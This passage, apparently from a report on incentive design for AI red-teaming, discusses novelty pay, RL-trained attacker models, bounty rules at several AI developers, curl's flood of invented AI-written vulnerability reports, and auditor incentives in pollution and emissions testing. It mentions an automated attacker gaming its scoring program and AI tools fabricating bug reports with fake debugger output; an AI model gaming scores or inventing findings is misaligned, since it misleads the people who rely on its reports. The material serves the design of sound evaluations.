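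The bonus changed where people searched. Messages from the novelty group were slightly more diverse than those from the control group and, on average, covered different subjects. However, the chatbot's replies were not consistently more diverse. The researchers suggest that participants may have had similar ideas about what would count as new, so they left the familiar subjects for the same unfamiliar ones. A single score can't prevent this, because it shows people that a reply resembles earlier ones but not which subjects remain unexplored.

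Novelty pay looks better if we exclude replies with very low harassment scores. The novelty group's remaining replies were significantly more novel at every minimum score tested, and at some minimums the group also did better on the combined measure. But this comparison leaves out the attempts that produced nothing harmful, and the novelty group had more of those. A sponsor would need to know the total number of replies that were both novel and harmful.

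In the first experiment, the novelty group delivered more novelty-weighted harassment per euro of bonus, partly because its members earned less under the formula. In the second, it delivered less per euro.

The draft is unfinished, with notes to the researchers themselves and gaps where tables should go. It gives the recruitment figures of 521 and 554 in one place and "over 200 participants" in others, without explaining the difference. A later version is a chapter of Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026). The chapter still discusses a backfiring effect and adds a comparison of stronger and weaker performers, but its numbers may differ from the draft's.

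The experiments test how people search but not how honestly they report, because the website recorded every message and a program scored every reply. Participants could not hide a failed attempt, save a finding for later or inflate its severity. They also worked for about half an hour on one small model and one kind of harm. A professional with several weeks might be able to pursue both harm and novelty, either together or one after the other. Rehse and colleagues suggest that evaluators first look for new areas and then try to produce harm within them.

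Even when evaluators submit something original, reviewers may discard it. *Incentives and Creativity in Groups* (Sarrazin, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 640 participants that measured the quantity, quality and originality of ideas. Under every payment scheme, groups systematically discarded highly original ideas when they evaluated and selected from their own work. The task was a kind of word puzzle unrelated to AI, but a sponsor that pays for novelty and then has hurried staff sort the submissions could have the same problem.

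### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

Much red-teaming now uses AI models as attackers, and some developers train these models by reinforcement learning. The attacker proposes an attack, a scoring program rates the result, and training makes highly rated attacks more likely. The score therefore influences which attacks the model tries, as pay does for a human evaluator.

If the score measures only success, the best strategy is to repeat the attack that works most often. Suppose an attacker knows three attacks, which work 90, 80 and 30 percent of the time. Using the second or third lowers its average score, so training pushes it toward using the first every time. Early luck makes this worse, because an attack that happens to work in the first few rounds gets tried more often, and one that the attacker never tries can't earn a reward.

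*The Attacker Moves Second* describes an attacker narrowing its search in this way. Early in training against one defense, its simple attempts all failed. It then found a few that partly worked, quickly refined them, and settled on one attack tailored to the details of that defense. This suited the researchers, because one reliable attack is enough to show that a defense fails, but a developer looking for different vulnerabilities to patch would have learned about only one.

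The usual remedy is to reward variety as well. One method adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacker spreads its attempts. If the bonus has weight w, the best strategy uses each attack in proportion to

exp(success rate / w)

so a larger w spreads the attempts more widely. For the three attacks above, the results are as follows.

| Weight on variety | Share of attempts using each attack | Average success |
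|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 0%, 0% | 90% |
| w = 0.1 | 73%, 27%, 0.2% | 87% |
| w = 0.5 | 47%, 39%, 14% | 78% |

Variety lowers the success rate here even though the attacker is no less capable. A sponsor that compares two automated red teams by success rate alone could therefore choose the one that searched less.

Entropy can also be raised by rewording one attack a hundred times if the formula treats every wording as different. Measuring the distance between meanings, as Rehse and colleagues did for people, deals with rewording but rewards strange text. Multiplying the novelty and harm scores, instead of adding them, ensures that a bizarre but harmless reply earns nothing.

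A third approach divides the possible attacks into a grid and keeps only the best one in each cell. Any working attack can fill an empty cell, but replacing the best attack in a crowded one is difficult. The search program in *The Attacker Moves Second* used such a grid, with length and diversity as its dimensions. The researchers found that this program beat a simpler one in a few settings, though they doubted that the choice of program much affected how well the attacks worked. They were trying to break defenses, so they didn't test whether the grid produced a better map of the weaknesses.

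None of these methods helps if the score is wrong. In one case, the attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* raised its score by exploiting a general quirk of language models, which revealed nothing meaningful about the defense. The researchers checked all of their attacks by hand for this reason. They recommend looking at what an attacker is doing as well as its score, and the same advice would apply to a bounty hunter whose earnings suddenly jump.

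### Paying for coverage, and who writes the list

Paying for coverage means paying evaluators to search particular areas and record what they tried, with the same fee whether or not they find anything. This removes the incentive to stay where breaks are easy, and it produces the record of failed attempts needed to calculate a success rate. But it also removes any direct reward for finding a break, so an evaluator could make a few halfhearted attempts in each area and collect the fee.

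Requiring a minimum number of attempts helps, but spreading a fixed budget over more areas makes each null result weaker evidence. As the earlier calculation showed, 300 failed attempts in one area are fair grounds to think that the success rate there is below 1 percent. The same budget divided among ten areas allows only 30 attempts in each. If each attempt in one of those areas had a 9 percent chance of working, all 30 would still fail about 6 percent of the time. A sponsor with six weeks has to trade the number of attack types tested against how much it learns about each.

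Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list and how to describe it, and Feffer and colleagues show that the wording affects the results. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found thirteen ways in which the instructions varied. They then took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had an AI model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to launch 100 attacks on each of five models, 22,500 in all, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

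| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / with a specific example of harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without worked examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without definitions of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed instructions varied widely by type of harm and by model. For physical harm, more detail steadily reduced the attack success rate, from 14.6 to 12.5 percent. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7 to 16.0 percent, then rose to 22.7 percent with the most specific instructions. The drop for physical harm was particularly large in the largest of the five models, where attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time under broad instructions but only about 5 percent under either of the more detailed versions. The researchers think that naming a dangerous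 request outright makes the model refuse, while a broad instruction lets the attacker find requests the model will answer.

This makes a low success rate ambiguous for the developer with a biology filter. With narrow instructions, evaluators test for the harm that the filter is supposed to stop. Broad instructions may raise the rate by sending evaluators to less guarded subjects nearby. Neither rate is wrong, but readers need to see the instructions to know what the rate measures.

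The findings on length, examples and definitions are less certain. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the other features came with the five original sets of instructions. If the sets with examples were also better written, the study would overstate the effect of the examples. The study also measured success rather than variety. Worked examples give an attacker a pattern to imitate, which could raise the success rate while narrowing the search. A sponsor that chose its instructions by success rate would add examples and drop definitions, even though evaluators who share a definition of harm are more likely to report the same things.

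Pay was one of the thirteen features in the review. Feffer and colleagues recorded payments from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for experts, and noted that some exercises paid for performance. Their experiments did not examine pay, so it's unclear from the study whether a bounty would strengthen or weaken the effect of the instructions. A tester paid only for successes might ignore a list of areas, while one paid for coverage would have a strong incentive to follow it closely.

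Sponsors can also combine these measures, but the formula they choose affects which findings earn more. Under the novelty formula in Rehse and colleagues' first experiment, a mildly harassing but very original reply (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27) earned more than a seriously harassing reply of a familiar kind (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). A sponsor can avoid this by paying nothing for findings below a minimum severity and letting novelty affect the amount only above that level. Rehse and colleagues favor such a minimum, based on their results for replies above a certain level of harassment. However, they applied that threshold only after the replies had been collected, and no participant in either experiment worked under such a rule.

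The developer might therefore pay a fixed fee for working through its list, with a minimum number of logged attempts in each area, and add a bounty for findings above the floor. The list would still contain only dangers the developer had already thought of, so the developer could reserve part of the fee for areas the evaluators choose, and ask them to explain each choice before they start.

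## Running a bounty or contest: which reports come in and which stay out

If the developer adds a bounty to its plan for the biology filter, it has to write rules, and hunters will read them before choosing an attack. Each rule affects which findings are worth reporting.

Brundage and colleagues proposed bounties for bias and safety problems in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). In 2022, OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on ChatGPT's problematic outputs. It drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. Rethink Priorities, which studied safety bounties in the first half of 2023, reported one researcher's view that no entry had taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable, though some added examples of known problems. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's design and would have asked each entrant for several examples of one specific issue. OpenAI excluded model safety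 from the security bounty it opened in April 2023. Its explanation, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, was that safety problems are not discrete bugs that someone can fix directly.

### What is in scope

OpenAI (2026) still applies some of that thinking in the public Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March. The program pays mainly for failures of AI agents, such as when hidden text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private data. General jailbreaks are out of scope, and so are other ways around the content policy unless the hunter can show a real safety or abuse impact. Flaws outside the listed categories may earn a reward case by case if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI could fix them in discrete steps.

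This rule attracts reports of problems that an engineer can fix. It discourages reports of diffuse problems, such as a model giving slightly worse medical advice to people who spell badly. That problem might harm more people, but it has no single fix. The case-by-case clause allows reports of unexpected problems, but a bounty hunter who needs the money will prefer a category that OpenAI has promised to pay for.

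OpenAI handles jailbreaks in private programs, such as its biology bounty. Anthropic's ongoing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its classifiers, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. Accepted participants receive the same set of harmful biology questions, which makes their submissions easy to compare. A participant who gets one dangerous answer with a trick that works on no other question has little reason to report it, even if that answer is the one a real attacker would need.

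| Program | What earns money | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or misbehaving agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software | $172,000 with bonuses |
| Anthropic's safeguard bounty | Universal jailbreaks, judged on biology questions | $35,000 |
| Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest | Hijacking agents through hidden instructions | $300,000, shared among winners |

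The size of the rewards affects who takes part. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, put the top payment in OpenAI's safety program at $7,500, when the company's security program paid up to $100,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, which widened the gap. Someone who can do both kinds of work has an obvious reason to look for software flaws instead of safety problems.

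Scope rules can also depend on how new a product is. OpenAI multiplies the reward by 1.30 for flaws in recent features, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*. This gives hunters a reason to examine the least-tested code. Anthropic's security bounty rules classify preview and beta products as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably means lower rewards. Anthropic thus avoids paying full price for flaws that its own staff may be about to catch.

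A contest organizer controls scope even more closely, by building the targets. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for several leading developers, relaunched its Arena in October 2026 with a contest to hijack AI agents. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI were sponsoring the prizes. Gray Swan scheduled new scenarios every week until November 2, which gives contestants a reason to move on from the first easy one. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents take much more technical expertise to set up than attacks on chatbots, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to try.

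### How much proof to demand

An attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty. This rule excludes flukes that engineers couldn't reproduce, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. For example, hidden text on a web page that hijacks one agent in five wouldn't qualify, even though it would let the attacker take over about 200 agents if 1,000 visited the page.

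A hunter who counts their own attack's successes can also pass the test by luck. If the test requires at least five successes in ten trials, an attack that works 40 percent of the time will pass in 37 percent of batches, and a hunter who runs three batches has a 75 percent chance of getting at least one that passes. The sponsor can prevent this by rerunning the attack on its own, for a number of trials that it announces beforehand.

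For its security bounty, Anthropic asks for a working demonstration of every vulnerability and enough detail to reproduce it. It may close reports written by a scanner or an AI model without payment if they turn out to be false or merely theoretical. Asking for a demonstration makes the hunter, who knows the finding best, do the first round of checking. It also turns away people who notice a real weakness but lack the skill to exploit it.

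OpenAI pays a bonus for good proof. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* puts it at 15 percent. The article repeats OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, for which the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. That total is consistent with a $30,000 base multiplied by 1.15 for proof, 1.30 for a recent feature and 1.15 for the highest loyalty tier. Good proof alone would add $4,500 to the base. Because hunters get the bonus only on accepted findings, it improves reports of successful attacks but doesn't reward good documentation of failed ones.

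### Who grades severity

The open-source data-transfer project curl used to pay $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, told a conference in February 2026 that this was why every report arrived labeled critical, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*. "Every" was presumably an exaggeration, but Stenberg (2026) later wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over the last few years, the maintainers could quickly place more than 90 percent of submissions below the "high" grade. He added that researchers almost never understated a problem.

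Money can't be the whole explanation, because curl had already stopped paying when Stenberg complained that people still treated every minor discrepancy as a vulnerability. An accepted flaw gets an entry in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, and some reporters may want the credit. By contrast, *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a large report with no bounty at stake. An automated Anthropic service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November and rated 44 of them low and one medium. This is only a hint of what severity labels look like when nobody is paid for them, since it was a single report and curl had signed up for the service.

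Sponsors usually grade the reports themselves. Anthropic's safeguard bounty pays on a sliding scale, at the company's sole discretion, based on an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. This gives hunters little basis for disputing a decision and makes the rubric harder to game. But a hunter with a borderline jailbreak can't estimate what several more weeks of work would earn, and may give up.

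Publishing a scale would help with this, provided it suits the purpose. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could get the technique. A technique scores zero on the last measure if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense for describing risk, which is the scale's purpose, but a bounty program that used it to set rewards would pay less for the findings that took the most work and more for one that had leaked.

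### Paying the first to report, and when

Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, which *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes as winner-take-all. Anthropic's security bounty follows this rule and pays only once for vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Without such rules, a hunter could split one flaw into ten reports or have friends report it again.

Paying only the first person to report a flaw makes hunting a race. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30 to 40 percent of submissions and notes that researchers may spend weeks on a flaw only to find that someone else is paid for it. Hunters therefore favor new programs, high payouts and easy bugs. An AI developer would receive a burst of familiar attacks in the first week and perhaps not much afterwards.

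Racing to file first also makes reports less detailed. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) argues that the treatment of duplicates discourages detailed submissions. OpenAI's 15 percent bonus for proof may not be enough to offset this. Suppose good proof takes two days to build and a rival has a 10 percent chance each day of filing first. A hunter who waits has an 81 percent chance of earning 115 percent of the bounty, which averages 93 percent of what an immediate report would earn. Waiting earns less than filing immediately once the daily risk passes about 7 percent. Anthropic's rule helps because the first report counts only if the company can fully reproduce it.

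A developer loses information when it discourages duplicate reports. If nine people independently find the same way through a biology filter, the developer should want to know that it is so easy to find. Rethink Priorities expected learning this to be one of the main uses of safety bounties. Individual submissions would rarely teach a developer much, but the frequency of each type would show which attacks are easy. The developer could pay a small sum for duplicates that arrive within a week of the first report, though some participants would then share their findings with friends.

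Hunters also choose when to file. Suppose a hunter has a finding worth $30,000 and expects a bonus campaign next month to add 30 percent. Waiting would earn another $9,000, and it pays on average if the chance of a rival filing first is below 23 percent. When OpenAI raised its security rewards, it removed one reason to wait by applying the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for and promising to make up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days. Hunters who expect the same treatment next time don't need to hold findings back for a higher reward. It is hard to count how many hunters hold findings back, since there is no record of a finding until it is filed.

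### What hunters must keep quiet

Participants in Anthropic's safeguard bounty sign a nondisclosure agreement. They may say that the program exists and that they take part, but they may not describe a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic is less strict in its security bounty, where it supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing and wait for written confirmation. The difference is arguably justified, because a jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's.

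Strict secrecy suits people who want money or access to the model. It deters academics who need to publish and bounty hunters who depend on their reputation, some of whom may prefer to release a jailbreak without claiming the bounty. Rethink Priorities, by contrast, worried that a private bounty would pay people to keep quiet about failures they would otherwise have made public. For the type of program it liked best, it recommended that organizers publish every submission they judge safe to release.

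Secrecy also protects less when other people can find the same flaw. Anthropic gave this as a reason in November 2026 when it announced that other companies would get 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws found by its models before it publishes them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that the change doesn't generally cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

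### What happened at curl

Even well-run software bounties receive many reports that don't uncover a bug. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), which analyzes Google's internal data, states that most reports to its programs don't produce any product bug. The change at curl was that reports that looked real became easier to write.

Curl's bounty began in April 2019. Stenberg estimated that about one in six reports used to describe a real security flaw, but that by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. At $500 per check, as in the earlier example, the cost of checking per real flaw rises from $3,000 to between $10,000 and $15,000. One report from May 2025 described a flaw in a function that didn't exist, and included a proof of concept and fake output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program.

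The maintainers tried milder remedies first. They asked reporters to declare any use of AI on a form, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. They banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. Then, in January 2026, they received seven submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, and Stenberg decided to end the bounty from February 1. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes his explanation, which described a serious mental toll and reporters who tried too hard to twist whatever they found into a critical vulnerability.

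On February 4, Stenberg wrote that, on the early data, turning off the bounty might not make much difference. A member of his conference audience said that a project with no bounty had seen a 600 percent increase in invented reports. But within months, these had almost disappeared and large numbers of accurate reports had replaced them. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes him crediting mainly better AI tools, since many other projects had seen the same change. Maintainers were also receiving reports of the same flaw several days in a row, which puts even more pressure on hunters to report quickly.

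Curl's experience therefore offers little support for the idea that ending a bounty stops bad reports, though it does show that people will send good ones without being paid by the project. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, counted hundreds of reports in the few months before October, all written with some help from AI. They typically described the code accurately but did poorly at separating ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, estimated that each report takes hours to days of work and noted that better reports take longer to assess. On October 26 the project began sending low- and medium-severity reports to its public tracker so that more people could share the work. Stenberg accepted that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws.

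An AI developer could have the same trouble if it receives many plausible jailbreaks, because experts have to grade the answers even though rerunning a prompt is quick. The developer with six weeks should work out how many submissions its experts can grade before deciding how large a prize to advertise.

### Where the failed attempts go

None of these rules gets participants to report failed attempts, because those reports still earn nothing. Reporting them may even help rivals by revealing which attacks don't work. Software companies can accept this gap because they mostly want flaws to fix, but a developer trying to measure the strength of its filter also needs to know which attacks failed.

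An organizer that hosts the test can recover some of this information. When Anthropic tested a prototype of its classifiers, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, or about 16 hours each. Jikguard's *Anthropic offers $20,000 to whoever can jailbreak its new AI safety system* reports that nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, so the $15,000 reward went unclaimed. Anthropic then ran a public challenge, in which 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams earned $55,000 between them. One passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal jailbreak, and two needed several jailbreaks.

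Numbers like these are far more informative than an unclaimed prize alone. But the 300,000 chats can't be used as the denominator of an attack success rate, because many were probably steps in the same attack or idle curiosity, and the total doesn't show which techniques people tried. The earlier null result was also a poor guide to what a larger crowd would do, though the comparison is loose because the prototype had refused too many harmless questions and the public challenge set a different task.

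### Remedies and their costs

If a developer already controls access to its filter, the natural remedy is to log attempts automatically. Anthropic already gives bounty participants a free version of its model for authorized red-teaming only, which would make their attempts easier to separate from ordinary use. But a log doesn't record ideas that hunters rejected without trying, or attacks they practiced on another company's model, which they have reason to do if they fear the sponsor will patch an attack before they can claim it. Reading 300,000 chats at one minute each would also take 5,000 hours, so an AI model would have to do most of the sorting, and it would make mistakes.

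The sponsor could also pay participants to document unsuccessful attempts. Giving each of the 339 participants $100 for an account of what they tried would have cost $33,900, on top of the $55,000 in bounties. An open offer would invite fraud, because an AI model can write an account of a search that never happened for a few cents. The sponsor would have to check each account against the logs and pay only people who had agreed on a plan beforehand. Rethink Priorities suggested a similar arrangement, in which hunters propose issues to explore and the organizers commit to prizes for certain findings. Paying for the search would turn the bounty into a set of small contracts, which take more work to manage and involve fewer people.

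A refundable deposit penalizes invalid reports. One reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each real bug, which would discourage any report with less than an even chance of acceptance. The same $10 would deter almost nothing where the bounty is $2,000. If an AI model writes the report for $2, sending it would still be profitable with any chance of acceptance above 0.6 percent. A deposit of about $500 would raise that threshold to 20 percent, but many students and hobbyists couldn't risk that much. Readers of Hackaday's *The CURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) saw the same dilemma, and one suggested giving forfeited fees to charity, which would stop the sponsor from profiting when it rejects a report.

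Reputation limits require no money up front. HackerOne, which runs bounties for Anthropic and many others, has restricted reporters with a low ratio of verified to unverified submissions and capped the number of reports a person can send in a given period. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) compared policies of this kind in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*. They traced invalid reports partly to hunters' weak incentive to check their own work, and proposed a policy that would let hunters with different abilities each do the amount of checking that suits them best. Zhao, Laszka and Grossklags (2017) also considered misallocated effort. Both papers base their policy conclusions on economic models and were written before chatbots could produce a convincing report in seconds.

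A required ratio, like any penalty for rejected reports, also deters some doubtful submissions that would be worth checking. A cap gives a productive hunter a reason to save findings for next month. Neither works against people who can open a new account, as curl's maintainers learned, unless newcomers start with very few privileges. OpenAI's loyalty tiers instead reward regular contributors with larger bonuses. That gives them a reason to protect their standing by sending sound reports, and perhaps also by not criticizing OpenAI in public.

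Strict entry rules can exclude talented people with no track record. The best performer in Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. The new Arena has beginner challenges and training certificates, and its top performers may be invited to work on real tests. This lets outsiders with no technical background build a reputation. It also gives participants a reason to please Gray Swan, whose customers include the developers of the models that participants are trying to break.

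## What happens when the tested party chooses and pays the tester

The developer with the biology filter could hire a testing firm for a fixed fee instead of running a bounty. This is a client-pays arrangement, in which the party under test chooses and pays the tester. We lack good measurements of how this affects red-team reports, but inspectors in many other fields work under the same arrangement, and economists have studied several of those fields. The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India, where researchers changed the arrangement for randomly chosen plants and then checked the auditors' numbers.

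### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the class that the researchers studied hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules, audit teams had to requalify every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports.

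Yet regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Many auditors also charged too little to have taken all the samples. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000.

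The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, covering the audits for 2009 and 2010, at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. In the control group, 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of a real audit and left a small margin.
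- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

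Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. This gave the researchers two readings from each of these plants, taken close together, one under each set of rules. The readings for suspended particulates, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter, show what the auditors had been doing.

| Share of particulate readings | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
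|---|---|---|
| Control plants, just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Control plants, over the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Plants under the new rules, just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

Readings can bunch just under a limit without anyone lying, because plants might spend exactly enough on pollution control to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit to suit them. In either case, though, the back-checks would have bunched there too.

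The auditors also reported fewer very clean readings than the back-checks found, which is odd if they only wanted to please their clients. Duflo and colleagues suggest that recording a number slightly below the limit cost less than taking and documenting a proper sample, even when the sample would have given a cleaner reading. Some of the distortion therefore came from auditors skipping work, which a low fee encourages regardless of what result the client wants.

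Across all pollutants, about 56 percent of back-check readings at control plants met the legal limits. Auditors falsely reported compliance for roughly another 29 percent. The new rules cut these false passes by about 80 percent, to around 5 percent of readings. They also reduced the average understatement of pollution levels by nearly 70 percent, though this estimate is smaller and less certain when the comparison is limited to the same audit firms.

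Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired it. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain that difference, and neither can the firms' higher income, which they could have spent on better work for all their clients.

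### Whether the plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at control plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary.) Most of the difference was in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was small and could have been chance. A few extremely dirty control plants also accounted for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings.

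The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up, but mostly not enough to comply, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to how the regulator enforced the limits. Accurate reports changed behavior where the regulator was likely to act on them, and it rarely penalized smaller violations. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost their utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent for plants at more than ten times the limit.

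### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each change separately.

They also doubted that the parts would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no checks can keep the money and still invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling still has a reason to skip the sampling. Random assignment made the earlier condition for suppressing a finding harder to meet by removing most of the business an auditor could lose by reporting it, and back-checks did so by raising the chance that the suppression would be discovered.

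The evidence about two of the parts, pay for accuracy and back-checks, is weaker. Pay for accuracy began only in the second year. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump at control plants. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, but it was not assigned at random, so something else that changed between the two years could be responsible. Auditors also became more accurate at control plants soon after a back-check of one of their clients, presumably because they realized it could happen again.

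The accuracy bonus is an unusual outcome-based reward. It depends on how closely two measurements agree, so an auditor gains nothing simply by passing or failing a plant. But it had a possible loophole because the score averaged the differences across pollutants. Under the published formula, overstating one pollutant could offset understating another.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the colleges started colluding with the auditors they checked. In a typical year, about 30 percent of plants in each group failed to submit a report. The dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to report, although statistical corrections for this left the main results much the same. The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures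 far from definitive.

### The ban on contingent fees

Financial auditors face the same conflict, since a company usually chooses and pays the firm that examines its accounts. The accounting profession addresses one form of this conflict mainly by banning contingent fees, which are fees that depend on the result of the work. In the United States, the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants forbids members to accept contingent fees from companies they audit, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has a similar rule. Both rules also cover other services to the same client, because an accountant who earns a share of a client's tax savings, for example, has a stake in the accounts that record them.

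The ban exists because an audit is useful only if people who weren't there believe it. If the auditor earned $100,000 for approving the accounts and $20,000 for rejecting them, an investor would learn little from an approval. Nor could the investor easily repeat the audit to check whether the money had affected the auditor's decision.

The accountants' ban on contingent fees would also cover a fee for finding errors, so a red-team bounty would look improper by their standards. Their argument is weaker for bounties, though, because a sponsor can check a bounty hunter's finding by rerunning the attack. It applies most strongly to a firm hired to say that a filter is safe. Like an auditor's opinion that nothing important is wrong, that conclusion is much closer to a null result, which leaves the sponsor no attack to rerun.

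The ban on contingent fees covers only the fee terms in the contract, so it does not address the tester's wish to be hired again. Suppose a testing firm gets a flat $50,000, and a harsh report would cost it an average of $30,000 in profit from future work. It has the same incentives as a firm that expects no future work and earns $50,000 for a pass and $20,000 for a fail, but only the second firm's fee is contingent on the result.

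In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. They list American reforms that followed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the financial crisis, including an oversight body for auditors of public companies, limits on the other services that auditors may sell to their clients, and a 2008 agreement that credit rating agencies would be paid upfront. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also testified in favor of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

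### Car emissions tests with a fixed price

New York State's car inspections are close to a test of what a fixed fee achieves when the client still chooses the tester. Private garages do the emissions tests, and the state sets the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage can't charge more for a pass or cut its price to attract drivers. But drivers can choose any garage, and many spend far more there on repairs and servicing than on the test.

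Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million car tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 garages and other test stations. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year. The researchers then examined whether stations with more rivals nearby passed more cars, after allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood.

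Stations with more nearby rivals did pass more cars, though the effect was small. Each additional station within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on which other factors the analysis included. Since only about 7 percent of cars failed, at the low end of that range one more rival led stations to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect seemed to level off after about the sixth rival.

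Bennett and colleagues didn't retest any cars, so they had to infer leniency from pass rates. Areas with many stations might differ from areas with few in other ways, so the researchers looked for cases in which competition should have no effect. Some stations test only the vehicles of a city government, a university or a utility, so they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of rivals nearby. Competition also did not affect the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

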